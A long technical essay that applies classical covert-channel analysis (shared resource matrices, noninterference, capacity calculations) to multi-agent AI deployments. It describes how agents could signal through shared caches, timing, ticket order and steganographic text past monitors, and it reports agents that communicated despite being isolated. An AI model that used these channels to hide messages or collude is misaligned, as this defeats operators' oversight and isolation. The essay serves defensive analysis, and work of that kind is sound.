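Grouping tokens worked considerably better for most of the other models in that test. Fake packets did not slow the reply but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

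McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI added an "obfuscation" field containing random text of varying length, Microsoft copied this for Azure, and Mistral added a similar parameter, "p". Other providers declined to make changes or did not respond. After the fix, Microsoft no longer considers the attack on Azure a practical risk, but this is a judgment about current attacks. A score of 92.9 percent means the traffic still reveals a lot, and random text does not hide the timing.

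Encrypted traffic can also reveal what groups of agents are doing. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models, along with 2,838 runs in which several agents worked together. From encrypted traffic alone, their classifier identified the model with 97.7 percent accuracy and the prompt's category, out of six, with 76.7 percent accuracy. It identified which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing with up to 90.7 percent accuracy, and could still detect the task from only one agent's traffic. The conditions favored the eavesdropper, who had labeled examples of every category and knew where each run began and ended. All the agents also ran the same small model.

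Both studies examine side channels, where information leaks to an eavesdropper without the user or the model deliberately sending it, so the results don't measure how much a cooperating sender could transmit. The classifier in *Whisper Leak* sorts each conversation into one of two categories, which reveals at most 1 bit, while a sender who controlled the sizes of hundreds of streamed messages could presumably convey far more.

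### What to log and what to slow or separate

The distinction matters to designers mainly because storage channels are usually much easier to log. Creating a file, filling a table or attaching a printer is a specific operation, and the system can record who performed it and when. Timing channels, however, use normal activity. Gligor thought it practically impossible to audit the processor and memory channels, because a log of every turn on the processor would be enormous, slow the machine down and contain little useful information. Developers therefore have to slow or obscure these channels, or stop sharing the resource.

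Zhao and colleagues divide the work similarly in *AgenticOS*. The system records each of the agent's calls as a structured event. A gateway pads outgoing content and controls the pace at which it is sent, and the innermost part of the system allocates processor time in a fixed pattern to make it harder to signal through the schedule.

An agent may make a few hundred tool calls in a session, while a processor switches between programs many times a second, so an operator can easily record the time of every call an agent makes. The operator can't tell from those times, though, whether a four-second pause was a message or just a slow step. Logging them is still useful for a later investigation, but it's a weak reason to leave the channel at full speed.

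Who can act on a channel also does not depend on its type. An operator can log files and pace outgoing messages without anyone's help. If the model runs on a provider's servers, however, the operator cannot see or change the cache or the processor schedule. Proctor and Neumann recommended that each processor handle only one security level and that different levels share only devices built for the purpose, such as disk drives and network units. An operator with its own hardware could follow this advice by keeping agents that must not communicate on separate machines. An operator that rents access to a model would need the provider to separate them.

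## Listing every channel

An operating system can have covert channels even if it has been proved to enforce its access rules. Millen learned this just after he proved that an experimental security kernel (the core of an operating system) satisfied the standard model of military access rules. The kernel's designer explained in a meeting how a program at a high security level could signal to one at a lower level by using up the disk quota. The model governed access to data such as files, but it did not cover the disk quota. An operator has to find a channel like this before slowing it.

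### The shared resource matrix

Early searches for covert channels were mostly informal, and each formal method worked only with a particular specification language. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) proposed a table that an analyst can fill in from an English description, a formal specification or program code.

The analyst lists every resource that more than one program can observe or change, then splits each resource into attributes, because one program may be able to see only whether a file is locked while another sees only its size. The attributes become the rows of a table, and the system's operations the columns. The analyst marks a cell R if the operation refers to the attribute and M if the operation modifies it. In an English description, words like "if" and "checks" usually indicate an R, and words like "set" and "replace" an M.

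Suppose the payment agent and the documentation agent share a package cache, a ticket queue and a log, and the policy lets information flow only from the documentation agent to the payment agent. The agents can use three operations, and the queue software performs a fourth:

- Installing a software package checks whether the cache already has a copy, reports the answer, and stores a copy if there was none. It also writes the package's name as the latest log entry.
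- Filing a ticket sets its text. The documentation agent may file tickets for either agent, and the payment agent only for itself.
- Viewing tickets shows an agent the tickets addressed to it, in order.
- After each installation, the queue software sorts the tickets. Those that mention the latest package in the log come first, and the rest follow alphabetically.

Neither agent may read the log. In the table below, parentheses indicate marks that the analyst adds in a second pass.

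| Attribute | Install package | File ticket | View tickets | Sort tickets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored packages | R, M | | (R) | (R) |
| Ticket text | | M | R | R |
| Ticket order | | | R | M |
| Latest log entry | M | | (R) | R |

The second pass looks for indirect references. Viewing tickets shows their order, which the sorting step sets after consulting the log. Viewing therefore refers indirectly to the log, so the analyst adds an R for the log. An installation produces the log entry and also consults the stored packages, so the analyst adds an R for those too. Kemmerer repeats this step until no new marks appear and calls the result the transitive closure of the matrix.

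Only a row with both an R and an M can be a channel, because someone has to change the attribute and someone has to notice. All four rows qualify here. The analyst then examines each reference and reaches one of four conclusions, which Gligor labels with letters:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L | The policy already allows this communication | The documentation agent files a ticket for the payment agent |
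| S | The sender and receiver are the same | An agent reads a ticket it filed for itself |
| N | The receiver learns nothing useful | Ticket order does not reveal whether the cache already had a package, because the log entry is the same either way |
| P | A potential covert channel exists | The documentation agent learns from the cache, or from the order of its tickets, what the payment agent has installed |

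The channel through ticket order is easy to overlook. A designer who checked only which agents could open the log would find nothing wrong.

Kemmerer sets four minimum conditions for a storage channel. Both programs must have access to the same attribute, the sender must be able to change it, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and the two must have some way to start communicating and stay synchronized. The matrix helps with the first three, but the fourth takes "imagination and insight into the system being analyzed". For a timing channel, both programs also need a time reference such as a clock.

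His worked example was a small file system with eight operations. Five of its attributes had both marks, and two of those were potential storage channels. He also reports that the method revealed several channels in a secure network front end, the fastest of which could carry 5,000 bits per second in the worst case. The front end's designers then changed it to block or slow the channels.

### What the matrix can miss

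Kemmerer says that the matrix does not guarantee that the analyst has found every channel. One reason is that descriptions leave out limits. In his English description, any number of programs can have a file open at once. In working software, the list of those programs may have a maximum length, and filling it produces an error that another program can notice. Similarly, if the package cache runs out of space, storing one package may push out another, which creates a channel through free space that the table above doesn't include.

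Side effects can also cause omissions. An instruction may cause the system to load a page of memory and update an internal table that doesn't appear in the instruction's own code. Kemmerer therefore recommends repeating the analysis as the design becomes more detailed, down to the program code, although this makes the matrix much larger.

A matrix built from documentation can omit many relevant operations. Gligor compared a matrix based on the reference manuals for Xenix, a version of UNIX, with an automated analysis of the source code of Secure Xenix. The comparison covered three internal variables, and the matrix omitted about half of the relevant operations for one and a third for another. Three variables in one system are too few to give a general error rate, but the result suggests that a matrix for an agent could have similar gaps if it is built from the short tool descriptions that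 the model receives. Millen recalls that people liked the matrix partly because they could apply it with only a list of commands, a practice he did not recommend.

The matrix can reveal timing channels, but only if the analyst knows to add the right entries. Kemmerer used it to find one after adding a row for the system clock and an operation that lets a program give up the processor early. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, states that the matrix works for storage channels but not for timing channels, which is too strong. For systems that must control timing channels, Gligor recommends considering every independent source of timing, including the processor and input/output devices.

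To avoid a "combinatoric disaster", Kemmerer also assumes that only one program is active at a time and that each operation finishes before the next begins. Agents usually run at the same time, so a matrix for them also needs rows for whatever they compete over, such as network capacity when two installations run at once.

### Tracing flows through specifications and code

Information-flow analysis examines a specification or program statement by statement. The statement "a := b" copies b into a, so information flows from b to a. The statement "if v = k then w := b else w := c" also moves information from v to w, because someone who sees w may be able to tell whether v equals k. The policy requires the receiving variable to have a security level at least as high as the source. A tool turns this rule into formulas, and an analyst tries to prove them, usually with a theorem prover. Each formula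 the analyst can't prove indicates a possible covert channel.

These tools produced many false alarms. When analysts applied one to SCOMP, a secure computer made by Honeywell, they could not prove 68 formulas, but only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels. In another case that Gligor cites, a tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false.

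The main cause is that the tools need a fixed security level for every variable. A file has one, but an internal table that serves programs at several levels does not. The tools may therefore report a flow as illegal even though the code checks the programs' permissions before the flow can occur. Millen says researchers informally called these false alarms "formal flows".

The analysis can also miss channels, because it covers only what is in the specification. Much of SCOMP's code, including code for performance monitoring, auditing and debugging, had no counterpart in the specification. Its developers considered this code irrelevant to the security policy, but Gligor points out that it may still contain variables programs can use to signal. The shared log in the agent example is this kind of software.

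Analyzing the source code could in principle reveal every storage channel except those caused by hardware. It also lets the analyst account for permission checks, which removes many false alarms. But applying one such method to Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years.

### Noninterference

One program cannot signal to another if deleting all of the first program's inputs to the system would not change the outputs the second receives. This condition is called noninterference. Gligor presents the definition by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, which treats the trusted computing base as an abstract machine that takes inputs from programs and returns outputs to them.

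Let w be any sequence of inputs that ends with one from program Y, and let Y(w) be the output that Y receives for that last input. Let w/X be the same sequence with all of program X's inputs removed. X is noninterfering with Y if, for every such sequence,

Y(w) = Y(w/X)

In the agent example, suppose the documentation agent has one ticket about a package called "fonts" and another about a package called "ledger". The payment agent installs "ledger", and when the documentation agent then views its tickets, the "ledger" ticket comes first. If the analyst deletes the installation from the sequence, the tickets are in alphabetical order and "fonts" comes first. The two outputs differ, so the payment agent interferes with the documentation agent. The definition also covers delayed effects, because it requires every later output to stay the same after the deletion.

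Nobody can check every possible sequence one by one. Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem" replaces that task with a check on single steps. Two states of the machine are equivalent for Y if Y could never tell them apart, now or later. X is noninterfering with Y exactly when every input from X leads from each state to one that is equivalent for Y. In practice, the analyst decides which variables Y can see and proves three things:

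- Y's outputs depend only on the variables it can see.
- Inputs from a higher-level program do not change those variables.
- Hidden variables never affect the visible ones.

According to Millen, noninterference gives fewer false alarms than flow analysis, but the false alarms return if the analyst chooses the visible variables badly. The method also needs a formal specification or source code. In 1993 Gligor thought it impractical to apply the method by hand to a large system, and no tools could handle a system that size. He considered it best suited to proving that separate programs are isolated from each other, because a kernel with many shared variables will usually fail the test.

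Tools have improved since then, as the computer-checked proof for the LLMbda system shows. But any such proof applies to a formal model of the system. If that model's outputs are only values and error messages, the proof does not rule out a signal in how long a reply takes.

### Potential channels, real channels and repeatable searches

All of these methods can list channels that nobody could use. Gligor distinguishes potential channels, found by analyzing specifications or code, from real ones, for which someone can describe a scenario that works on the running system. For example, the UNIX operations for reading and writing a file call the same internal function with different settings. Some information flows in that function occur only during writing, so a program that reads a file cannot use them.

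In other cases, an operation changes a shared variable in a way that isn't useful for signaling. For example, the UNIX operation that starts a new program increases a counter in the table of open files but doesn't take up a place in the table, so it can't serve a channel that depends on filling the table.

The ticket-order channel is only potential if the documentation agent never has more than one open ticket, because a single ticket is always first. If the queue software enforces a limit of one, the operator can safely remove the channel from the list. If the agent hasn't had two tickets open at once so far but no limit prevents it, the channel should stay on the list, since the agent could file another. The channel should also stay if the operator would remove it only because nobody has thought of a working scenario, since a capable agent may think of one.

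Developers also had to search in a way that others could check. Gligor considers arbitrary, undocumented methods unacceptable if evaluators cannot repeat them on test cases they choose themselves. For example, an evaluator could pick a variable and confirm that the developer had found every operation that reads or changes it. This is better evidence that the list is complete than the developer's assurance of a thorough search, though it is not proof.

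### Does an agent need a specification?

Schroeder de Witt argues that exhaustive removal of covert channels is "practically unavailable" with trained agents. Programmers can write a conventional program to a specification, but a model learns its behavior in training, so there is no complete account of what it will do. Tools for interpreting a model's internal workings help only if those workings are legible, and deliberate obfuscation can defeat the tools.

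*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) makes a similar argument. Classical analysis examines something that people can read, such as source code, whereas an agent is an opaque model that produces open-ended language and media. The paper therefore proposes to monitor the agent's outgoing data and measure how much a set of adversarial encoders can get past the monitor. This measurement is useful, but a better encoder might get more through.

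The missing specification is less of a problem than these arguments suggest, because the old analysis never certified the sender. The columns of the matrix list operations that the system offers, and none of them describes the program that uses them. Gligor assumed that the sender was a Trojan horse, and the analyst asked what any program could do with the trusted computing base. Replacing the Trojan horse with a language model changes no marks in the matrix. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that classical confinement already allows the sender to use any coding scheme.

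A separate proposal was to certify senders. Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, describes a scheme in which a site would examine each program for Trojan horses before certifying it for a given security level. The rationale was that application code should be easier to examine than a kernel. Schroeder de Witt's objection is strong against this scheme, since nobody can read a model's weights and rule out hidden behavior.

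The objection is also partly right when a model is part of the trusted computing base. Suppose the company replaces its sorting software with a language model that reads the tickets and the log and decides the order. Nobody can specify exactly what determines its decisions. Formal specifications sometimes have a similar gap, leaving the result of an operation open. Kemmerer's rule in that case was to assume the worst and mark the operation as referring to every attribute. For the sorting model, the analyst would put an R next to everything it can read and an M next to everything it can change. This keeps the analyst from missing a channel for lack of a specification, but it may add many that aren't real. The operator can shorten the list by restricting the model's access.

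### An environment that keeps growing

The size of an agent's environment is a stronger reason to doubt that the list can be complete. The trusted systems of the 1980s offered a fixed set of operations, whereas an agent may have a command line, a browser, a package manager and a dozen outside services.

Letting the agent write its own programs doesn't necessarily make the list longer, because those programs still act through the operating system and the processor. Outside services are harder to analyze, since the operator cannot inspect their code or see which other customers share their storage. Adding new tools also makes an existing matrix incomplete. Kemmerer advised updating and rechecking the matrix whenever the system changed.

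Channels created by security flaws are even harder to list. A matrix built from documentation lists what operations are meant to do, so it may omit an operation that a flaw gives an agent. Analyzing the code can reveal some of these flaws, but the analyst may make the same mistake as the programmer. Gligor says a complete analysis should also cover hardware, including processor instructions and registers, but he found little practical work on hardware or source code.

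Two OpenAI reports from 2026 show that these gaps matter in practice. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published in August, reports that agents meant to work in isolation communicated through shared infrastructure. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes tests in which agents on isolated tasks passed data to each other through shared hardware. However, researchers had assigned the agents to communicate and usually suggested a channel or supplied a protocol, according to 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026).

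The August report is the stronger evidence about whether a list of channels is complete, because the agents used a path that the operator's isolation had failed to close, without being asked to look for one. The October tests show that isolated tasks could still communicate, but provide little evidence about whether agents would try this without instructions. Neither report can establish how many other paths remain. Such tests are a good way to prove that a channel exists, even in hardware for which the operator has no specification, but they are a poor substitute for a systematic list, because a failure to find a channel may only mean that the agents tried the wrong things.

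### Text as a single row

Open-ended language causes a different problem. A report that an agent writes and a client reads is easy to list as one row, with an M for writing and an R for reading, but the analyst cannot list all the messages that the agent could hide in the report.

The possible timings and lengths of an agent's output are fairly easy to describe, so an analyst can add rows for them. Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent can also signal by choosing among acceptable summaries, phrasings or orderings. These options are much harder to list, because whether one is acceptable depends on what a reader would find normal.

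Zhao and colleagues suggest fixed formats for highly sensitive work, with fields that accept only listed values. A form with three fields and four options in each has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible contents, few enough for an analyst to print on one page. A free-text summary of the same facts might have millions of acceptable versions. The agent can still signal through its choices on the form, but the analyst knows every choice it has.

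The extent to which an operator can list the channels therefore differs across the deployment:

| Part of the deployment | Can the operator list it exhaustively? |
| --- | --- |
| The operator's own tools, with fixed formats | Largely, for stored values and output choices, if the source code is available and has no undiscovered flaws |
| Files, queues and logs in the sandbox | Largely, for stored values, with the same conditions |
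| A model that makes decisions inside the trusted part | Only by assuming that everything it can read affects everything it can change |
| Services run by other companies | The connections to them, but not what happens inside |
| Shared processors, memory and network equipment | No, though separate hardware removes the need to list what the agents would have shared |
| Free text, images and code that the agent sends out | The paths, but not the messages they could hide |

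Operators can make more of a deployment listable by removing tools and replacing free text with forms, but they cannot do this for every output. The payment agent's correction has to be working code, and no form with a short list of options could include every correction the company might need.

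## Calculating how many bits a channel can carry

The next step after listing the channels is to calculate how fast each can carry information. This is easy for the form with 64 possible contents, which carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. It is harder when some signals take longer to send than others, because a sender can convey information faster by using the quick signals more often.

### Counting the messages that fit into a given time

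In 1989 Jonathan Millen adapted a technique of Shannon's to covert channels. It involves counting how many different messages a sender could fit into a given time. Gligor recommends the method for the formal analysis required at class A1 of the Orange Book.

Suppose a reply that takes one second means 0 and a reply that takes two seconds means 1. Let N(t) be the number of different sequences that last exactly t seconds. A sequence starts either with a 0, which leaves t − 1 seconds to fill, or with a 1, which leaves t − 2 seconds. Therefore

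N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

This gives 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 sequences for the first five seconds, and the number soon grows by a factor of about 1.618 per second. Each extra second therefore adds log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.694 bits, so the capacity is about 0.694 bits per second. A sender that used 0s and 1s equally often would average 1.5 seconds per bit, or only 0.667 bits per second.

In many operating-system channels, the time needed to send a bit also depends on the bit before it. Millen's method represents this with a graph of states. Two states are enough for most channels, because the current state depends only on the last bit sent. From each state the sender can send a 0 or a 1, so there are four transitions, each with its own time.

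Gligor works through an example from Secure Xenix, where the table of files in use (the inode table) has a limited number of places. To send a 1, the sender makes sure the table is full, so the receiver gets an error when trying to open a file. To send a 0, the sender leaves a place free, so the receiver can open the file. Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds and closing one takes 0.2, according to measurements in Shieh's *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems* (1999). Each bit also needs two switches between the sender and receiver, which take 3 milliseconds each.

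| Table before | Bit | What the programs do | Table after | Time with switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 1 | Receiver fails to open a file | Full | 18 ms |
| Full | 0 | Sender closes a file, receiver opens one and closes it again | Not full | 18.4 ms |
| Not full | 0 | Receiver opens a file and closes it again | Not full | 18.2 ms |
| Not full | 1 | Sender opens a file, receiver fails to open one | Full | 30 ms |

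Let N₀(t) be the number of sequences that last exactly t milliseconds and start with a full table, and N₁(t) the number that start with a free place. Splitting each group by its first bit gives one equation per state:

N₀(t) = N₀(t − 18) + N₁(t − 18.4)

N₁(t) = N₁(t − 18.2) + N₀(t − 30)

Over long periods both numbers grow by the same factor x every millisecond, so N₀(t) = A₀xᵗ and N₁(t) = A₁xᵗ for some constants A₀ and A₁. Substituting these and dividing by xᵗ leaves

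A₀(1 − x^(−18)) = A₁x^(−18.4)

A₁(1 − x^(−18.2)) = A₀x^(−30)

Multiplying the two equations together removes the constants:

(1 − x^(−18))(1 − x^(−18.2)) = x^(−48.4)

With more states, the same step requires setting a determinant equal to zero. If the equation has several solutions, the largest gives the capacity. Here the largest solution is x ≈ 1.0336, so the capacity is log₂ x ≈ 0.04763 bits per millisecond, or 47.63 bits per second.

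Gligor also gives an informal formula, 1/(Tr + Ts + 2Tcs), where Tr is the average time to read a bit and reset the channel, Ts is the average time to set it, and Tcs is the time to switch programs. For the inode table, these are 12.1, 3.05 and 3 milliseconds, which gives 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or 47.28 bits per second. The formula amounts to averaging the four transition times, assuming the sender uses all four equally often. The best sender is slightly faster because it uses the 30-millisecond transition for about 22.5 percent of bits instead of 25 percent.

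The two results are close here because three of the four times are nearly equal. Gligor reports differences of at most 20 percent in Secure Xenix when a 0 and a 1 take similar times, but warns that the gap can be much larger when developers slow only some operations. If they add a full second to every failed attempt to open a file, the transitions that send a 1 take 1,018 and 1,030 milliseconds. The informal formula then underestimates the channel at 1.9 bits per second. Millen's method gives about 4.2, because the sender can encode its message mostly in quick 0s with an occasional slow 1.

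### What to assume and what to measure

Millen's method requires transition times as an input. Asarin and Dima (2010) make a similar point about the early finite-state model, which assumes that the time needed to send a bit is known. Their paper *On the computation of covert channel capacity* also covers channels where the same input can lead to different outputs. Some of these channels still have an exact solution, and for others the paper gives upper and lower bounds.

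The calculation deliberately assumes favorable conditions for the sender. It assumes that no other programs are running, even though Gligor cites an analysis in which other programs reduced bandwidth by up to about 75 percent. It also leaves out the time the sender and receiver spend synchronizing. They agree on their scheme privately, so a developer cannot know how long this takes, and leaving it out can only make the estimate too high. Shieh found that measured rates were lower than estimated ones and attributed this to other users' load and to noise.

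Even when an estimate assumes the fastest sender, Gligor wants each measurement to follow a realistic scenario for using the channel, because an operation's speed can depend on how it is used. By Shieh's measurements, the UNIX operation that changes a file's size takes 0.4 milliseconds to enlarge a file and 420 milliseconds to shrink one. Only shrinking frees disk blocks, so a developer who timed enlargement would greatly overstate the speed of a channel that depends on freeing them. The results also have to be repeatable, which is difficult for something as brief as a switch between programs. Gligor suggests timing the switch perhaps a hundred thousand times on a nearly idle machine and taking the shortest time.

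An operator could underestimate a channel's bandwidth by timing an agent's tool calls. A call may take several seconds because the model has to write it, but an agent with a command line can write a program once and let it open and close files at full speed. The calculation should therefore use the time the program takes to open and close a file.

Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) explains why assumptions about other users matter so much. In his example, a machine stores a single bit that three users can flip. One of them is the sender, and the receiver looks at the bit after each round. If the other users' flips are completely unpredictable to the receiver, the bit reveals nothing about the sender and the capacity is zero. If the receiver knows what the others did, the capacity is 1 bit per round. In between, the capacity is

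C = 1 − H(q)

where q is the probability that the others made an even number of flips, and H(q) is the entropy of that yes-or-no outcome. At q = 0.9 the capacity is about 0.53 bits.

A noninterference test would report a flow in all of these cases. Millen calls it pessimistic because it implicitly assumes that an attacker may know or control what everyone else does. That assumption seems right when the other users are copies of the same model. He also distinguishes bits per round from bits per second. A receiver that checks too often may find that nothing has changed, while one that checks rarely may learn a full bit each time but few bits per second.

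These choices leave a lot of room for judgment. Millen later joked that the field showed how rigorous its estimates were by calling them "bandwidth", an analog quantity measured in hertz.

### Using several channels together

Aggregation means using several channels together to carry more information. In serial aggregation, the sender sets several variables before handing over to the receiver, so the time spent switching is shared among several bits. With ten tables like the inode table, sending ten bits would take about 157.5 milliseconds instead of 211.5, raising the rate from 47 to 63 bits per second. The gain is much larger when setting and reading are quick. If together they took 1 millisecond per bit, aggregating ten bits would raise the rate from 143 to 625 bits per second.

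In parallel aggregation, several variables carry information at once. Gligor describes pairs of senders and receivers on separate processors, and approximates their total rate by adding the individual rates and ignoring switching time. Shieh describes a single-processor version in which one operation depends on several variables. For example, the UNIX operation that creates a file checks three variables in order and stops at the first failure. The receiver can observe four outcomes, a success or one of three errors, so each call carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. One variable alone would carry 1 bit, but the three together carry less than 3 bits because a failure at one check hides the results of the later ones.

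Some noisy channels can carry more in parallel than the sum of their separate rates. Shieh considers it clear that this cannot happen, which is true of the noiseless channels he analyzes. In Millen's machine, an operator could try to hide the sender's signal by flipping the bit at random. If the operator also records the flips in a log that the receiver can read, the receiver learns nothing about the sender's choice from either the bit or the log alone, but can recover it exactly from both. The two channels each have a capacity of zero but can carry 1 bit per round together, so an operator who measured each one separately would miss this capacity.

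The Orange Book neither required nor recommended considering aggregation, although Gligor thought developers should. The omission matters more for agents, since an operator may run many copies that are allowed to communicate with one another and can divide up a message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an extreme case in which an attacker who has compromised 10,000 of the servers that run a model could have each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, and finish before anyone had time to intervene.

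### Channels that carry a fixed amount and then vanish

Gligor calls a channel transient if it transfers a fixed amount of data and then ceases to exist. Capacity is a long-run average, so a transient channel's capacity is zero no matter how much data it carries. For example, an agent that can leave one 10-kilobyte file in a shared folder before its sandbox shuts down can pass on 80,000 bits. Gligor thought that developers had to analyze and handle transient channels that could leak a large volume of data, even though such channels might seem irrelevant.

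A channel that slows down indefinitely has the same problem. If a system makes an agent wait one second before its first signal and doubles the wait before each later one, the long-run rate tends to zero, but the agent can still send 20 one-bit signals in about 12 days. Agents usually work in sessions that end, so the total number of bits is a better measure than the rate for many of their channels.

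### Counting an agent's choices

If an agent picks one of k allowed outputs and does this n times, it can produce kⁿ different sequences. They carry at most

log₂ kⁿ = n log₂ k bits

This limit holds for any code the agent might use, but the operator has to count everything the receiver can observe. If an agent fills in three fields and may put them in any order, the choice among six orders can carry up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits per form, in addition to what the contents carry.

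Dividing the number of bits by the time taken to send them gives a rate, and Millen's method applies if the choices take different times. In the earlier example, an agent signals by retrying a web page, making between one and eight requests. The first request and the pause after the group take 10 seconds together, and each additional request takes one more second. If every group has a 17-second slot, long enough for eight requests, the agent sends 3 bits per slot, or 0.18 bits per second. Allowing sixteen requests would add a bit but lengthen the slot to 25 seconds, which lowers the rate to 0.16 bits per second. Shieh analyzes the same trade-off for a channel in which one program counts how many new processes another has started. Without fixed slots, the agent can start the next group sooner after a small count, and Millen's method gives a capacity of about 0.23 bits per second with up to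 eight requests.

The same calculation works for text, but the limit is very high. *StateBridge* (2026) calculates that a 64-token message from a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens can carry at most 64 × log₂ 150,000 bits, or roughly 1,100 bits. The paper's own method lets agents exchange the numbers a model computes internally instead of words. Limits based on counting tokens don't apply to these numbers, whose capacity depends on their numerical precision and on what the receiver can interpret.

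### Text that has to look ordinary

Most sequences of 64 tokens are gibberish, and a reviewer would notice them. If an agent's messages have to be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones, the hidden content cannot exceed the entropy of ordinary text. Where the next word is nearly certain, the agent can hide almost nothing. A choice between two equally likely words can carry 1 bit, while a choice between words with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent can carry only 0.47 bits on average.

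Suppose ordinary text has 1 bit of entropy per token. An agent that sends a 500-token message every 10 seconds could then hide up to 500 bits in each message, or 50 bits per second. That is 50 times the rate that the Orange Book considered acceptable in most settings, and one message could hold three 128-bit encryption keys. The retry channel would add only 0.23 bits per second, so slowing it would hardly change the total. An operator would have to estimate the actual entropy for the model and task in question, since it would differ greatly between a weather summary and a short story.

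According to Rinberg and colleagues, known methods can nearly reach the entropy limit if nobody changes the text in transit. Watermarks that must survive editing carry only about 1 bit for every 128 bits of entropy, or about 4 bits in the 500-token message. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the server and can therefore choose each token directly. A model that only writes text has less control over which token the software picks, so it may fall well short of the limit.

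An agent could also exceed the limit if nobody checks its text closely. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, in which an agent has to send less to be harder to detect. It adds that an agent can signal through several media by changing its messages, timing and tool calls as it works. The entropy of ordinary text therefore limits only what the agent can hide from an ideal reviewer, and the limit for a careless reviewer is closer to the one from counting tokens.

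### An experiment that measured the leak

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta et al., 2026) measured how much a sender could leak in ordinary-looking messages. The sender used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to read made-up incident reports and write short messages about them. A fixed program read each message and sent the incident to one of 16 destinations. The reports also had administrative fields that the task didn't need, and the sender tried to leak one bit of information from them.

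The sender produced several ordinary drafts, computed a number from the text of each, and sent the first draft whose number ended in the secret bit. If no draft matched, it wrote one more and sent it without checking. The receiver computed the same number to read the bit. The table shows results for 8,192 messages at each setting.

| Drafts checked | Secret bit recovered | Estimated leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
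| 1 | 74.4% | 0.18 bits |
| 2 | 87.0% | 0.45 bits |
| 4 | 96.5% | 0.78 bits |
| 8 | 99.9% | 0.99 bits |
| 16 | 100% | 1.00 bit |

With 16 drafts, 98.6 percent of incidents still reached the right destination, compared with 98.9 percent for an honest sender. General-purpose monitors could not tell the two senders apart. A monitor given the selection rule scored 0.972 over groups of 16 messages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second version of the sender, which imitated the honest distribution of messages more closely, reduced that score to 0.540 and still leaked the right bit 97.7 percent of the time.

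This is strong evidence that normal-looking messages can hide a signal, but the method is slow. Each additional bit per message roughly doubles the number of drafts needed, so hiding 10 bits takes about a thousand drafts. The sender also has to control how the drafts are generated and selected, which Pandey and colleagues compare to the control an attacker would have after taking over the agent's software.

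They then replaced each message with one of 17 fixed strings, one for each destination and one for a rejected message, so each message can carry at most log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits. The limit is much lower if the sender also has to do its job, because it can then signal only by making mistakes. At the observed error rate of 1.4 percent, the strings could carry at most 0.028 bits about the secret bit, even if the sender and receiver shared a key.

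That figure applies to a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the destination. For everything else the sender might know, Pandey and colleagues derive a looser limit of 0.163 bits per message, since the sender can choose both when to make a mistake and which wrong destination to pick. At that limit, a thousand messages could carry up to 163 bits, more than a 128-bit key. The operator must also estimate the error rate by checking a sample of the agent's decisions against the right answers. Neither limit is guaranteed if the receiver needs free text. Pandey and colleagues measure leakage mainly in bits, though they extend part of the analysis to measures based on what an adversary gains.

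### A certified limit for agents' messages

In *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, Tailor (2026) tries to turn such calculations into a limit that software can enforce. A small program, the verifier, checks every message before other agents can act on it. It examines the text, metadata, timing, any tool call and, where enabled, actions in the environment. It rejects a message that does not follow the fixed format, does not match the previous messages, or lacks a valid proof that the sender followed the rules.

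The rules remove many choices that could carry a signal. The verifier puts fields into a standard order and rejects unapproved synonyms for the same action. The agent must express its decision in a restricted intermediate form, which a fixed procedure turns into the message. When several decisions are equally good, public random numbers can determine which one the agent must take.

Tailor proves that the total leak over T messages is at most

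Σ (information in the intermediate forms) + Σ (residual budgets)

The residual budgets cover what the verifier does not fully control, including timing, tool calls, the division of text into tokens, and effects on the environment. The proof assumes that these budgets are correct, that no message bypasses the verifier, and that nobody has compromised it. The proof does not cover physical side channels. Tailor therefore certifies only that the numbers are added correctly. The operator still has to find those numbers by Millen's method, by counting, or by running trial encoders against the system, as *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* does.

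A second theorem sets a minimum for the channel's capacity. If the rules leave M equally acceptable decisions and the agent may choose among them, it can send about log₂ M bits per message. For example, four acceptable plans allow 2 bits per message, however strict the format.

The tests measured how much better a decoder guessed the hidden information than it could without the messages. In the strictest tests, which used synthetic tasks and deterministic controls, this advantage was 0.0000 and the estimated leak was 0.0636 bits. Results with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, depended heavily on the task:

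| Task | Decoder's advantage |
| --- | --- |
| Summarization | 0.024 |
| Group decisions | 0.036 |
| Tool use | 0.131 |
| Planning | 0.345 |
| Negotiation | 0.345 |

The high figures for planning and negotiation fit the second theorem, because these tasks leave many acceptable decisions. Low figures are weaker evidence, since a better decoder might recover more. In a separate test, an adaptive attacker gained an advantage of at most 0.05, but the worst-case estimate of the leak was 2.585 bits, equivalent to a free choice among six options. In a comparison of simpler defenses, the attacker's advantage was 0.000 with a fixed format alone, so the tests do not establish how much the proofs add.

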